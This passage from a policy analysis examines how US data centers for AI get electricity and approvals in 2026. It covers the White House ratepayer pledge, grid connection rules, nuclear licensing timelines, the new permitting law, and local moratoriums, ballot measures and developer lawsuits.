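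The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) commits companies to "build, bring, or buy" enough new generation for their data centers and to pay its full cost. They may buy from "new or otherwise additive power plants," so they can keep using the grid. They also promise to pay for the new lines and upgrades they need, and for power and equipment brought online for them, whether they use it or not. They agree to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states and, where possible, to make their backup generators available in a shortage.

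On paper, these commitments cover every cost that a data center could pass on to households, which makes the pledge more thorough than Kratsios's advice at CES. Its main weakness is that it doesn't specify where or when the new power must be available. A company could open a data center in 2027, sign a contract with a plant due in 2031, and claim to have kept the pledge, even though the region was short of power for four years. The pledge also doesn't define "additive."

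The pledge also has no means of enforcement. In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), Trump said that the companies "guarantee" their energy needs will not raise household electricity costs, and he made the pledge national policy. But neither the pledge nor the proclamation provides for inspections, reports or penalties.

Unlike the pledge, utility rates can be binding. AEP Ohio, a utility with heavy data center demand, requires operators to pay for at least 85 percent of their requested capacity for 12 years. A company that requested 1 GW and used only half of it would still pay for 850 MW, whether or not it had signed the pledge. In July a House committee voted 52–0 for a bill on data center costs, but it would only require state regulators to consider such standards, according to States Newsroom's *GOP govs join Trump pledge designed to shield ratepayers*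 (2026).

That week Trump announced nearly 200 more signers of the pledge, including utilities, developers and 23 Republican governors. The governors may matter most, because some have influence over the state commissions that set electricity rates. *Trump expands data center power price pledge* (Guillén, 2026) reports that Democratic governors said the White House had not contacted them. It also reports that energy experts doubted the pledge would do much for consumers and that critics called it a photo opportunity.

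### Household bills since the pledge

At the July event Trump predicted that as data centers open, "all of the electricity bills for American families will actually come down." Bills have shown little sign of falling so far. Climate Power, an environmental group critical of Trump, said that day that electricity prices had risen an average of 18 percent since he took office. Wright blamed the Biden administration for an earlier rise of nearly 30 percent. Neither figure separates the effect of data centers from that of fuel prices, storm repairs or aging power lines, and Climate Power's covers a period that began more than a year before the pledge.

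PJM's prices are a better guide, but they react slowly. Auctions held before the companies signed set the capacity charges that customers will pay until May 2028. In the first auction afterward, in July 2026, the price again hit the cap. Utility Dive reported that the independent market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion total cost to data centers, or 38 percent. For a household that draws 2 kilowatts at the peak, the data centers' share comes to about $7.60 of a $20 monthly capacity charge from June 2028.

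A data center can lower electricity bills if it helps pay for the existing grid. Governor Jeff Landry said that Louisiana's deal with Meta would save the state $2.6 billion. But Landry supports the project, and the savings he forecasts depend on Meta paying for long enough to cover the cost of the power plants that the local utility is building to serve it.

### Reliability, pollution and scarce equipment

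Neil Chatterjee, a former FERC chairman, and other critics warn that pairing data centers with power plants could send electricity to computers ahead of homes in extreme heat or cold, according to Energy Central's *Data centers should prepare to bring their own power, Wright says*. This is a serious risk when a data center takes over an existing plant, which is why Texas can demand the plant's output back. A new plant doesn't reduce the supply to other customers, but if it has no grid connection, its spare generators can't supply them in an emergency.

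Grid-connected data centers can help by running on backup generators instead of grid power for a few hours. In late January 2026, under emergency Order No. 202-26-06, the Energy Department let PJM require data centers to run their generators as a last resort. The department approved similar use of backup generation in September.

The objection about pollution is harder to answer. E&E News' *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas* reported that most companies with on-site plans are turning to gas even while they promote renewables. Many also accept inefficient generators because they can get them sooner, and so burn more gas per kilowatt-hour than a modern utility plant would. Supporters can reply that grid power for these data centers would often come from gas anyway, as it will for Meta's campus in Louisiana. Fuel cells emit about 92 percent less nitrogen oxide than the turbines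 first planned for Project Jupiter, but they still release carbon dioxide.

This gas use could eventually affect households even if they share no power lines with a data center. One Texas campus has contracted for 150 million cubic feet of gas a day, enough to run about 750 MW of engines. At that rate, 13 GW of on-site plants would use between 2 and 3 percent of American gas production. All 90 GW in Cleanview's count would use about a sixth, which could noticeably raise the price of heating and of electricity from other gas plants.

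Data centers may also outbid utilities for equipment. If a utility has to wait longer or pay more for a turbine, its customers bear the cost, even if the data center that bought the turbine is off the grid. The usual reply is that developers mostly buy small engines that utilities don't want, and their orders have encouraged manufacturers to expand. Thomas found only one project that planned to use heavy-duty turbines on site. But xAI has ordered five from the Korean manufacturer Doosan, and Google plans to use more than 1 GW of large Mitsubishi turbines in Wyoming. Smaller plants need transformers, switchgear and electricians, which utilities need too.

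## What the federal government can speed up

The federal government can do little about equipment shortages in the short run, but it can speed up its own approvals. That helps less with data centers on private land, because few of the approvals they need are federal.

### One data center, two sites

A developer who has just bought farmland for a 1 GW data center with its own gas plant first needs the county or town to allow industrial use of the land, and later to approve the building plans. A state agency then has to issue an air permit for the gas plant. The agency applies federal Clean Air Act standards but controls how quickly it reviews the application. Texas approved the gas plant in Abilene in six days, while Project Jupiter's developer in New Mexico gave up on turbines after thousands of public comments.

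States also have much of the authority over electricity. Wilson and Li (2026), in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*, explain that states regulate retail sales, local distribution and the siting of power plants, while FERC regulates wholesale sales and interstate transmission. Data centers have long counted as retail customers, so they have dealt mainly with state regulators.

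Federal agencies become involved only if the project has certain features. The Army Corps of Engineers must approve filling protected wetlands or streams, and FERC must approve new interstate gas pipelines. A developer who avoids wetlands, takes gas from an in-state pipeline and stays off the grid may need no major federal permit.

If the same project were on land that the Energy Department owns, the department would decide whether to lease the site, and the county usually couldn't use zoning to stop it. But the lease is a federal decision, so it would trigger a federal environmental review that the project might have avoided on farmland. The state would still issue the air permit.

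| Approval | Private land | Energy Department land |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the land | Local | Federal, through the lease |
| Federal environmental review | Only if the project needs a federal permit or substantial federal money | Yes |
| Air permit for the gas plant | State, under federal standards | State, under federal standards |
| Filling protected wetlands | Federal | Federal |
| Gas pipeline | Federal if interstate, otherwise mostly state | Federal if interstate, otherwise mostly state |
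| High-voltage grid connection | Federal and state | Federal and state |
| Retail price of grid power | State | State |

On private land, the only approvals such a project can't avoid are local and state ones. Kratsios's remark at CES that the biggest challenge was local is therefore an accurate description of the law, and will remain so unless many developers move to federal land.

### Federal land

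In 2025, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed "Special Compute Zones," each with room for at least 5 GW of AI computing, at old coal plants, at nuclear sites and on federal land "where local control is limited." The government would speed up permits and help finance power plants. In return, AI companies would have to protect their models better against theft by foreign governments. The proposal relies on companies being able to train models almost anywhere with enough power, though they prefer to serve customers from nearby.

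A Biden administration order had already opened federal land to AI data centers in January 2025, on condition that they run on clean energy. The Institute for Progress objected that gas would have to supply much of the power in the near term, and that the order had no full plan for faster permits. Trump revoked the order that July but kept the idea of using federal land. At a webinar that Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy held a week later, the nuclear engineer Ashley Finan said the two administrations' plans had a lot in common. Biden's had more about clean energy, carbon emissions and water.

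The Energy Department listed 16 possible sites in April 2025 and aimed to have data centers operating by the end of 2027. In July it chose four for the first round: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It began inviting developers' proposals that autumn, so the program had no finished data center when Kratsios spoke at CES. About two years remained to choose developers, sign leases, finish the environmental reviews and build, roughly the time a fast project on private land needs for construction alone.

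The advantages of these sites include large areas of secure land and, in some cases, heavy power lines left over from nuclear weapons work. But developers who lease them still compete with everyone else for turbines, transformers and electricians. The Institute for Progress cited a report that GE Vernova, the largest turbine manufacturer, was sold out beyond 2030.

### Exemptions and the fast track

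Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a federal agency must study the environmental effects of a major decision before it issues a permit, leases land or provides substantial funding. The most thorough study, an environmental impact statement, can take years. An agency can skip the detailed study for routine projects by applying a *categorical exclusion*, a finding made in advance that a class of actions normally has no significant effects.

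The AI Action Plan called for more categorical exclusions for data centers and the power plants that serve them. It also proposed wider use of FAST-41, a 2015 program that coordinates agency reviews but doesn't waive them. Agencies that review a FAST-41 project must agree on a timetable and post it on a public website, where anyone can see a missed deadline.

Trump signed an executive order on 23 July 2025, the day he released the Plan, that turned these recommendations into instructions. It covers data centers that need more than 100 MW of new power for AI, along with their power plants, power lines and other equipment. A project can also qualify if its sponsor commits at least $500 million. The order directed agencies to find exclusions from NEPA review that they could use, and to presume that federal funding doesn't trigger a review if it covers less than half of a project's cost. It also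 directed the Environmental Protection Agency to look for ways to simplify its rules on air and water permits.

In January 2026, the Army Corps named data centers in a general permit for commercial development. A developer who qualifies can fill up to half an acre of wetland without waiting for an individual permit. The change helps developers who can design around most of the wetlands on a site. But a gigawatt campus can cover hundreds of acres, and many will need to fill more wetland than the permit allows.

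The order's main weakness as an answer to the shortage Kratsios described is that private data centers often fall outside NEPA altogether, so an exclusion from review saves them no time. The order should help more with supporting infrastructure, such as interstate pipelines and power lines across federal land. Finan's fellow panelist Jared Dunnmon, a former Pentagon AI official, feared a "say-do gap" because the government might not provide the staff and money to carry out the Plan.

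### Rules for connecting large users

The federal government has more influence over connections to the high-voltage grid, which often take years. On 23 October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider national rules for users that draw more than 20 MW. He suggested that data centers willing to cut their power use during shortages should get faster connection studies, perhaps in 60 days, and that large users should pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need.

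Wright could start the process but not decide its outcome, because FERC is an independent commission. He also wanted FERC to act in an area that states considered theirs to regulate. He argued that a large user seeking to join the interstate grid is asking for transmission service, which FERC already regulates. FERC had set standard terms for connecting power plants since 2003, and Wright saw no reason to treat large users differently.

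*FERC Orders Revisions Of Data Center Grid Access Policies* (Goldberg, 2026) reported that FERC responded on 18 June 2026 by telling the regional grid operators to write their own rules, rather than issuing the national rule Wright had advocated. It used *show cause orders*, in which it made a preliminary finding that each operator's rules appeared unreasonable because they lacked proper terms for large users. FERC gave the six operators under its authority 60 days to defend their rules or propose better ones, and 30 days to explain how they would find enough generation.

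The orders apply to new users of at least 50 MW that connect at more than 69 kilovolts. Wilson and Li describe what FERC wanted to see:

- Operators should finish studies in 60 to 90 days and demand growing financial commitments, so that speculative projects drop out early.
- A large user should guarantee a minimum payment toward upgrades, even if it never opens or uses less power than planned.
- A user that agrees to cut back should be able to get a cheaper or earlier connection, and to draw spare power while the utility finishes its upgrades.
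- A new power plant near a data center should be able to start early if it produces no more than the data center is expected to use each hour.

The last idea comes from the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the grid operator for the central plains. It works because power that a nearby customer uses immediately puts little extra strain on distant lines. SPP, which moved faster than any other region, filed its plan on 24 October 2025, the day after Wright's letter and before FERC had ordered anyone to act. FERC approved the plan early in 2026.

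The June orders did not themselves change any grid operator's rules or tell operators which rules to adopt, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. Wilson and Li expected little immediate effect on data centers but thought the orders would probably shorten the queues in the long term. They also thought states would find regional orders harder to challenge legally than a national rule. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators did not find their own, Howland (2026) reported in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*.

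The main proposals arrived on 16 November, five months after the orders. In *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, Patel (2026) counted five operators with different plans. PJM wanted to study data centers and power plants together in a one-year review, while others focused on flexible use, cost transparency or rules for customers that bring their own generation, according to Howland (2026) in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*.

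A combined review makes technical sense because a new plant can offset some of the strain from a new data center. It would take a year, much less than the 34 months the median power plant needed to get an agreement in 2023, but at least four times as long as FERC suggested for studying a large user. Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, argues that PJM's "mega queue" would slow down both data centers and new generation. He works for an association of corporate energy buyers, whose members want quick connections and would presumably welcome PJM's plan if they thought it would provide them.

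More than a year after Wright's letter, PJM's new process was still a proposal. FERC's reach is limited. The six operators serve nearly two-thirds of the country's electricity demand but don't include ERCOT in Texas. FERC also has to respect state authority, as it acknowledged when it rejected most of PJM's earlier plan. It can improve the terms for those waiting to connect to the grid, but utilities still have to build the substations.

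### Nuclear power

Kratsios named nuclear energy as a national priority at CES. The federal government has more control over nuclear plants than over gas plants, because no one can build or run a commercial reactor without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). If federal permits were the main obstacle to more power, faster licensing should help nuclear plants the most.

On 23 May 2025, Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear energy. One required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Another set a goal of having ten large reactors under construction by 2030, and the administration wanted to raise US nuclear capacity from about 100 GW to 400 GW by 2050. Most of these dates are well after the planned opening dates of the data centers that companies were working on in 2026.

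Two weeks after Kratsios spoke at CES, Trump made a much bolder promise at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He told technology executives to build their own power plants and said his administration would approve oil and gas plants in two weeks and nuclear plants in three. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI deal for Silicon Valley* that nuclear approval has historically taken four to five years. She writes that some small reactors might get it in under two years, but finds little basis for three weeks. Trump's own order allows the NRC 18 months. The gas promise is just as hard to keep, because states issue most of the permits.

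Trump also said AI would need more than double the energy the country now has. That is many times Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's highest forecast for data centers in 2028.

Even with an instant license, a large reactor would still take years to build. The newest large American reactors are Units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The NRC licensed them in February 2012, and they entered service in July 2023 and April 2024. Unit 3 therefore took about 11.4 years to build and test after it was licensed. If a similar reactor took 18 months to license and as long as Unit 3 to build and test, the total would be 12.9 years. Approval in three weeks would reduce that to about 11.5 years, a saving of 11 percent. Later reactors should be quicker, because Vogtle was an unusually troubled project whose builder went bankrupt during construction. But a plant that took half as long to build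 would still open years after the data center it was meant to serve.

Smaller reactors may eventually shorten construction, because factories could make more of the parts. TerraPower, which Bill Gates founded, applied in March 2024 to build a 345 MW reactor in Wyoming. NRC staff finished their safety review in December 2025, ahead of schedule, so licensing was already getting faster. TerraPower hopes to open the plant around 2030 and needs a second license to operate it. A gigawatt data center would need several such reactors.

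Restarting a closed reactor is faster than building one, but few are in good enough condition. Three restarts were under way when Kratsios spoke:

| Reactor | Capacity | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | 800 MW | NRC had cleared it to return to operating status; not yet producing power |
| Three Mile Island Unit 1, Pennsylvania | 835 MW | Planned for 2027, under a contract with Microsoft |
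| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 615 MW | Planned for early 2029, under a contract with Google |

Together they would supply 2.25 GW, slightly more than the on-site gas plants that data centers already had running by mid-2026. They would add steady power for Microsoft and Google without new emissions, but restarting them would nearly exhaust the supply of reactors that owners can bring back.

Companies usually plan data centers two or three years ahead. Sam Coffey, a reliability specialist at the power plant services company NAES, says large electricity users can be built in one or two years, while generation and transmission can take much longer. On that schedule, only the restarted reactors would be ready in time. Finan said in 2025 that she would watch for "steel and concrete in the ground" at nuclear and geothermal data center projects, which is a better test than the number of announcements or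 how quickly a license is issued.

### The new permitting law

Agencies can change their procedures, but only Congress can change the environmental statutes or how long opponents have to sue. The House passed a first attempt, the SPEED Act, 221 to 196 in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Permitting Revamp Passes House, Faces Fresh Test in Senate* (2025). Senate leaders unveiled a broader bipartisan bill in September 2026 and hoped to pass it after the November elections (Law360, *Senate Leaders Unveil Project Permitting Overhaul*).

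In October, former officials from the Trump, Biden and Obama administrations warned that without such a law the United States could lose a technological and industrial race with China. Political Wire's *U.S. Risks Losing Tech Race Without Energy Push* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's account, which cites long delays in building the transmission lines and other equipment that AI, chip factories and mineral processing need. The officials' agreement gives some support to Kratsios's view that infrastructure matters to the AI race, but it doesn't establish that infrastructure is the main constraint, and the bill they supported covered far more than AI.

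The Senate passed the permitting reform bill, which ran to more than 400 pages, by 62 votes to 33 on 20 November (Chastain, *Senate Passes Permitting Reform Bill, Sending It to the House*, 2026). Trump signed it on 3 December as the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (2026) calls it the biggest overhaul in decades of the federal process for such projects.

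The law cuts the time to sue over an energy project from five years to 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026). The general limit for challenging a federal agency's decision has been six years. Lenders dislike financing a project that a court might still stop, so the shorter deadline could bring construction forward even when nobody sues. It doesn't make courts decide faster once someone has sued, and opponents of a county's zoning decision normally sue in state court under state deadlines.

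The law also amends four environmental statutes, including the Endangered Species Act, and gives the federal government more authority over interstate power lines, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law* (2026). The added authority over power lines may matter more for AI than the environmental amendments. The Institute for Progress reports that an average new transmission line takes ten years, and that annual construction fell from 4,000 miles in 2013 to about 500. A long line needs consent from every state it crosses, so one refusal can stop it. Federal authority could get around a refusal, but even if the law halved the ten years, a line proposed in December 2026 would open around the end of 2031.

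Congress also meant the law to keep new AI data centers from raising consumers' electricity bills, according to One News Page's *Trump signs energy and infrastructure permitting reform bill at Interior Department* (2026). That would give the aim of the voluntary ratepayer pledge some basis in statute. But states still set retail prices, so protecting households will depend partly on state regulators.

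The administration says the law will unlock $1.5 trillion in energy investment, but the law's Democratic supporters expect a different kind of investment from the one Trump wants. *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (Portuondo, 2026) notes that Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, one of the bill's four main authors, wanted it to produce more renewable energy, which Trump has been reluctant to support. Faster procedures help only if officials are willing to approve projects. The nearly finished offshore wind farm that Senator Markey had raised with Kratsios was plainly stopped for reasons other than slow paperwork.

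Gearino and Lavelle (2026) reported in *Permitting Bill Clears Congress Amid Deep Divisions* that clean energy advocates joined fossil fuel companies in supporting the bill, while many environmental groups warned of disaster. A year earlier, during the debate on the SPEED Act, Earthjustice, the League of Conservation Voters and others had called it a "persistent myth" that NEPA reviews are the main cause of permitting delays, according to Latitude Media. More than 100 groups wrote to the House that the SPEED Act would tilt reviews toward developers at the expense of communities and direct courts to preserve that tilt.

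The critics are largely right about what delays data centers, since the longest waits are for grid connections and equipment. Their case is weaker for long transmission lines, which often cross federal land and need several federal permits. A reform limited to those lines would have kept most of the benefit for AI and exposed fewer other places to weaker review, though it might not have won 62 votes.

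Tribal groups separately objected that the bill would weaken the government's legal duty to consult tribes about projects that affect them, and they urged senators to vote no, according to reports collected in More Than Just Parks' *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*. Consultation takes time, but it also lets a developer learn about a burial ground or a water right before construction starts. People who lose their say in a federal review may still fight the project in court or at a county meeting, where the new law gives a developer much less help.

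## Local consent to data centers

According to MeriTalk, Kratsios told his CES audience that the biggest challenge was local and that communities had to benefit from the data centers near them. On 3 November 2026, voters favored limits in 40 of 41 local ballot contests on data centers, which bears out his diagnosis. His remedy of making sure communities benefit is harder to assess, because it depends on residents objecting mainly to costs a developer can repay.

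### Who can stop a data center

Zoning rules determine what may be built where. If they already allow data centers in a district, officials mostly check that the plans comply. If not, the developer has to ask for a change or an exception, and the local government can refuse or attach conditions. Trenton, a small city in southwest Ohio, amended its zoning in 2025 to allow data centers in an industrial district. It then approved a 250 MW project by the real estate company Prologis and issued a certificate that December confirming that the use was legal, according to *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026).

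Local governments can also limit noise, require a minimum distance from homes and decide whether the public water system will serve the site. Such rules can change a project without stopping it. For example, a developer who can't get enough water can often recirculate cooling water in a closed loop instead of letting it evaporate, though this usually uses more electricity.

These powers vary by state. An Illinois judge who dismissed a data center lawsuit on 6 November said a county board's authority includes "zoning, public health and building safety" (Raju (2026), in *Judge dismisses county’s first data center lawsuit*). Texas counties have almost no zoning power, and Arauz Peña (2026), in *Rural North Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats*, found that developers' legal challenges were making it hard for them even to slow projects down. Texas counties can still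 review plans, and in July a Hood County judge dismissed a suit by developers who wanted automatic approval for two projects (Rivas Valenzuela (2026), in *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*).

Tax breaks give officials another way to influence a project. Cities and counties negotiate property tax deals, while many states exempt the equipment from sales tax. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites research by the watchdog group Good Jobs First that puts the projected cost of the Texas exemption at $3.3 billion. Ending a tax break doesn't prohibit a data center, but it may make another state more attractive.

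State utility commissions set retail electricity rates and rule on many of the investments that utilities make to serve data centers. In Georgia, where voters elect the five commissioners, Democrats won two seats in 2025 and a third in November 2026. Ruddock reports that the third seat gave them control of the commission for the first time since 1996, and that data centers' effect on utility bills was a major issue in the campaigns.

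A moratorium temporarily stops approvals, usually so that officials can write new rules. Nashville's six-month pause on permit applications, for example, ended on 1 December 2026 with new data center regulations in place, according to Focal News' *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026). A ban that voters write into a city charter lasts much longer, because a later council generally can't repeal it without another public vote.

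### Polls and ballots

In a Quinnipiac poll from March 2026, 65 percent of Americans opposed building a data center in their own community. *Slowing data center construction signals the need for pro-growth reforms* (Dorsey and Wagoner, 2026) cites that poll and reports that by July at least 54 local moratoriums had passed and 12 states had introduced moratorium bills. Maine Governor Janet Mills vetoed a moratorium bill, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

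In October, a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Ohio held 21 of the 41 contests on 3 November. Illinois held seven, all of which went against data centers.

Voters across the country approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped or supported projects. In *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot contests*, Bonatesta (2026) counts five full bans and twelve partial ones among the 27. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

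These results overstate how united the country is. Data centers usually reach a local ballot because residents have organized against a project or fear one is coming, so the 41 places are not a random sample. Some of the Illinois questions were only advisory. The Quinnipiac poll is a better measure of national opinion, but it asked about people's own communities, and some who said no may be happy for a data center to go elsewhere.

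The votes for higher office may have wider effects, because a governor who wants a pause can affect far more projects than a town can. Ruddock reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for statewide pauses. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had urged her opponent, Greg Abbott, to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. They already had a model in New York. Ruddock acknowledges that candidates win for many reasons.

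### New York's pause

On 4 June 2026 the New York legislature passed a one-year moratorium on certain permits for large data centers, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Governor Kathy Hochul had said in May that she was not talking about "a flat-out moratorium." She didn't sign the bill, but on 14 July she imposed a narrower pause. By October the pause was central to her reelection campaign, as Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*.

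Hochul's Executive Order 62 directs the state's environmental agency to hold applications for discretionary permits from data centers that can use 50 MW or more, but it doesn't ban construction. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explains that the pause covers only applications the agency had not declared complete by the date of the order. The order doesn't affect local permits, and it exempts facilities that mainly serve manufacturing, research, education or medical care. A developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting a campus into smaller buildings, because the order counts facilities on adjoining sites as one data center.

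The pause has no fixed end date and lasts until the state's utility department finishes a study of data centers' effects on energy, water, air and noise. The governor's press release described a moratorium of up to one year, but the order sets no deadline for the study. In *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026), Phillips Lytle expects this mismatch to worry developers. In a related proceeding, the department has until 12 February 2027 to publish its proposals for connecting large users, according to DWT's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order* (2026).

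Estimates of how much development the order stopped differ widely. The order cites nearly 12 GW of data center requests in the queue for the state's grid, while Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the value at $10 billion. At the $38 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI estimated for a fully equipped Microsoft site in Texas, $10 billion would pay for only about a quarter of a gigawatt. The gap is probably due both to Bisnow's figure leaving out the computers and to most of the 12 GW being nowhere near construction.

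Governor Hochul said that progress "shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill" (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). Business groups replied that her pause on data centers could hurt New York (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*). Some legislators think the pause is too weak. Their bill would classify a data center as large at 20 MW and impose some obligations on much smaller ones. It was on its way to the governor on 2 December (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*). The law firm Hodgson Russ thought a veto by the end of the year was likely (*Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*).

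### The lawsuits

Developers have sued local governments over moratoriums and bans in several states. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*, their main claims are that officials exceeded their authority, denied developers due process, or violated equal protection by treating data centers worse than similar projects.

A developer who has obtained valid permits and spent substantial sums in reliance on them can often finish a project under the old rules if the rules later change, under the doctrine of *vested rights*. Trenton is a strong test of this doctrine. In November, about 80 percent of its voters approved a charter amendment against data centers of more than 25 MW, a tenth of the capacity Prologis had planned. Nine days later, Prologis sued in federal court, calling the amendment unconstitutional and saying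 it had already spent more than $42 million. Residents' lawyers want the city to revoke the project's zoning certificate, and the city says it will defend the suit.

Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, avoided such a fight by reviewing a project under the zoning rules in force when its developers applied. The city adopted stricter zoning for data centers in October, after they had applied. On 12 November its planning commission voted 5–0 for the project, Giella reports, with conditions that include state approval of the sewer and stormwater plans.

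Courts have so far ruled both for and against developers. A judge in North Carolina exempted a 750 MW project from Chatham County's one-year moratorium after its developer had spent $11 million, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. The project was for cryptocurrency mining, so the backlash isn't only against AI. In Nashville, a federal judge largely dismissed a suit by DC BLOX, which wants to build near the zoo, as Akers reported in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*. According to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*, the company had been inconsistent about what property right it was claiming, and the judge allowed it to try again. DC BLOX had another federal hearing in the first week of December.

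A moratorium can also fail because officials lacked the power to pass it. Logan County, Illinois, adopted a 12-month pause in May, but the county's chief lawyer declared it invalid. A $5 billion project then went back to the county for review (Olsen, 2026, *Data center moratorium declared invalid*). In Michigan, the developer of a 100 MW project on a former steel site is suing the city of Gibraltar over its one-year pause (Allnutt, 2026, *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium*). In Georgia, a company is suing DeKalb County for $30 million, claiming that the county approved its data center and then stopped it (WSB-TV, 2026, *$30M lawsuit claims DeKalb leaders approved building data center, then issued moratorium*).

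These cases give local governments a reason to act early. A town that sets limits before anyone applies takes little legal risk, while one that changes its mind after issuing permits may have to pay damages or let the project go ahead. But early bans rule out projects that residents might have accepted if they had seen the terms.

### Monterey Park and Port Washington

The investment firm HMC StratCap proposed a 247,000-square-foot data center in Monterey Park, a suburb of Los Angeles. It would have needed about 50 MW and stood less than 500 feet from the nearest home, according to Puresource News. Residents said it would cause noise and air pollution and raise electricity rates, Governing reported. The developer withdrew in March 2026. In June the city's voters banned data centers, with 86 percent in favor in the election-night count. The ban can be lifted only by another public vote.

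The likely stakes can be estimated roughly. A 50 MW site running at 80 percent would use about 350 million kilowatt-hours a year, as much as 33,000 average homes. If it used 0.36 liters of water per kilowatt-hour for cooling, about the national average for data centers in 2023, it would need

350 million kWh × 0.36 liters ≈ 126 million liters a year, or about 91,000 gallons a day.

The data center would have used roughly as much water as 300 households, so the city had more reason to worry about electricity, although cooling needs peak in hot weather. The project could have raised a lot of property tax. If it had cost as much per megawatt as Microsoft's Texas site, it would have been worth $1.9 billion, and California's basic 1 percent tax would have raised $19 million in the first year, shared among the city, the county, schools and other local bodies. Revenue would have dropped as the computers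 aged, and an ordinary data center with cheaper computers would have paid much less. The building would probably have had only dozens of permanent employees.

The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said the vote signaled that the area was "closed for business." Monterey Park gave up some tax revenue and a few jobs, but its residents avoided living beside the data center. The same computers could still affect regional electricity prices if they were installed in a nearby city on the same grid.

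Port Washington, Wisconsin, accepted a much larger project. Vantage Data Centers announced a $15 billion campus there in October 2025 with OpenAI and Oracle, according to Fox News. Even if the campus permanently employed 1,000 people, that would be only one job for every $15 million invested, so the local argument for it depends mostly on tax revenue. A campus this size can draw close to a gigawatt. At the average rate, it would use about 1.8 million gallons of water a day, but closed-loop cooling could reduce that to a small fraction.

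The dispute in Port Washington came to focus on *tax increment financing*, in which a city uses the extra property tax from a development to pay for its roads, sewers and other costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campus raises the taxable value of a site from $10 million to $1.01 billion. At a combined tax rate of 1.5 percent, the extra $1 billion yields $15 million a year. If the city owes the developer $150 million for new sewers and roads, that revenue repays the debt in ten years, ignoring interest. Until then, schools and the county receive tax only on the original $10 million.

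The developer bears much of the risk in such a deal if it pays for the work up front. But residents may wait a decade for most of the promised revenue, and by then the buildings could be worth less. On 7 April 2026, 66 percent of Port Washington's voters chose to require public approval of tax increment districts above $10 million, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). Monterey Park banned data centers, while Port Washington's measure lets voters reject this kind of financing for future ones.

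### Whether refused projects stop or move

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned in *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge* (July 2026) that public opposition could reduce America's lead in AI unless policymakers and technology leaders win support for the infrastructure. The warning is right only if local refusals reduce data center construction nationwide rather than shift projects elsewhere.

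Dorsey and Wagoner make a similar argument for growth. They say Bloomberg put the cancellations and delays of early 2026 at half of all planned construction, and they blame these partly on local moratoriums, along with tax code changes and grid delays. But the Bloomberg report, published on 1 April, was about the industry's reliance on electrical equipment from China. New York's pause and nearly all the ballot measures came later, so the equipment shortage explains the early slowdown better than local opposition does. Local opposition could matter more for data centers due to open in 2027 and 2028.

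According to the same article, moratoriums push projects to places with more predictable rules, such as Texas and Florida. If so, most of the computing capacity still gets built. The 12 GW of requests in New York is about 3 percent of the 390 GW that data centers had requested in Texas by mid-2026. Many requests in both queues are speculative, but a developer who leaves New York can still apply elsewhere.

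Moving takes time, though, and a 250 MW site like Trenton's would earn about $2.9 billion a year at the rent Microsoft agreed to pay in New Jersey. A developer who loses such a site late in the process may also have to start again in another grid-connection queue. Refusing a site that already has power therefore costs much more than turning away a plan at the first meeting. If connected sites are the scarcest part of the infrastructure, as much of the evidence on power suggests, late refusals make that shortage worse.

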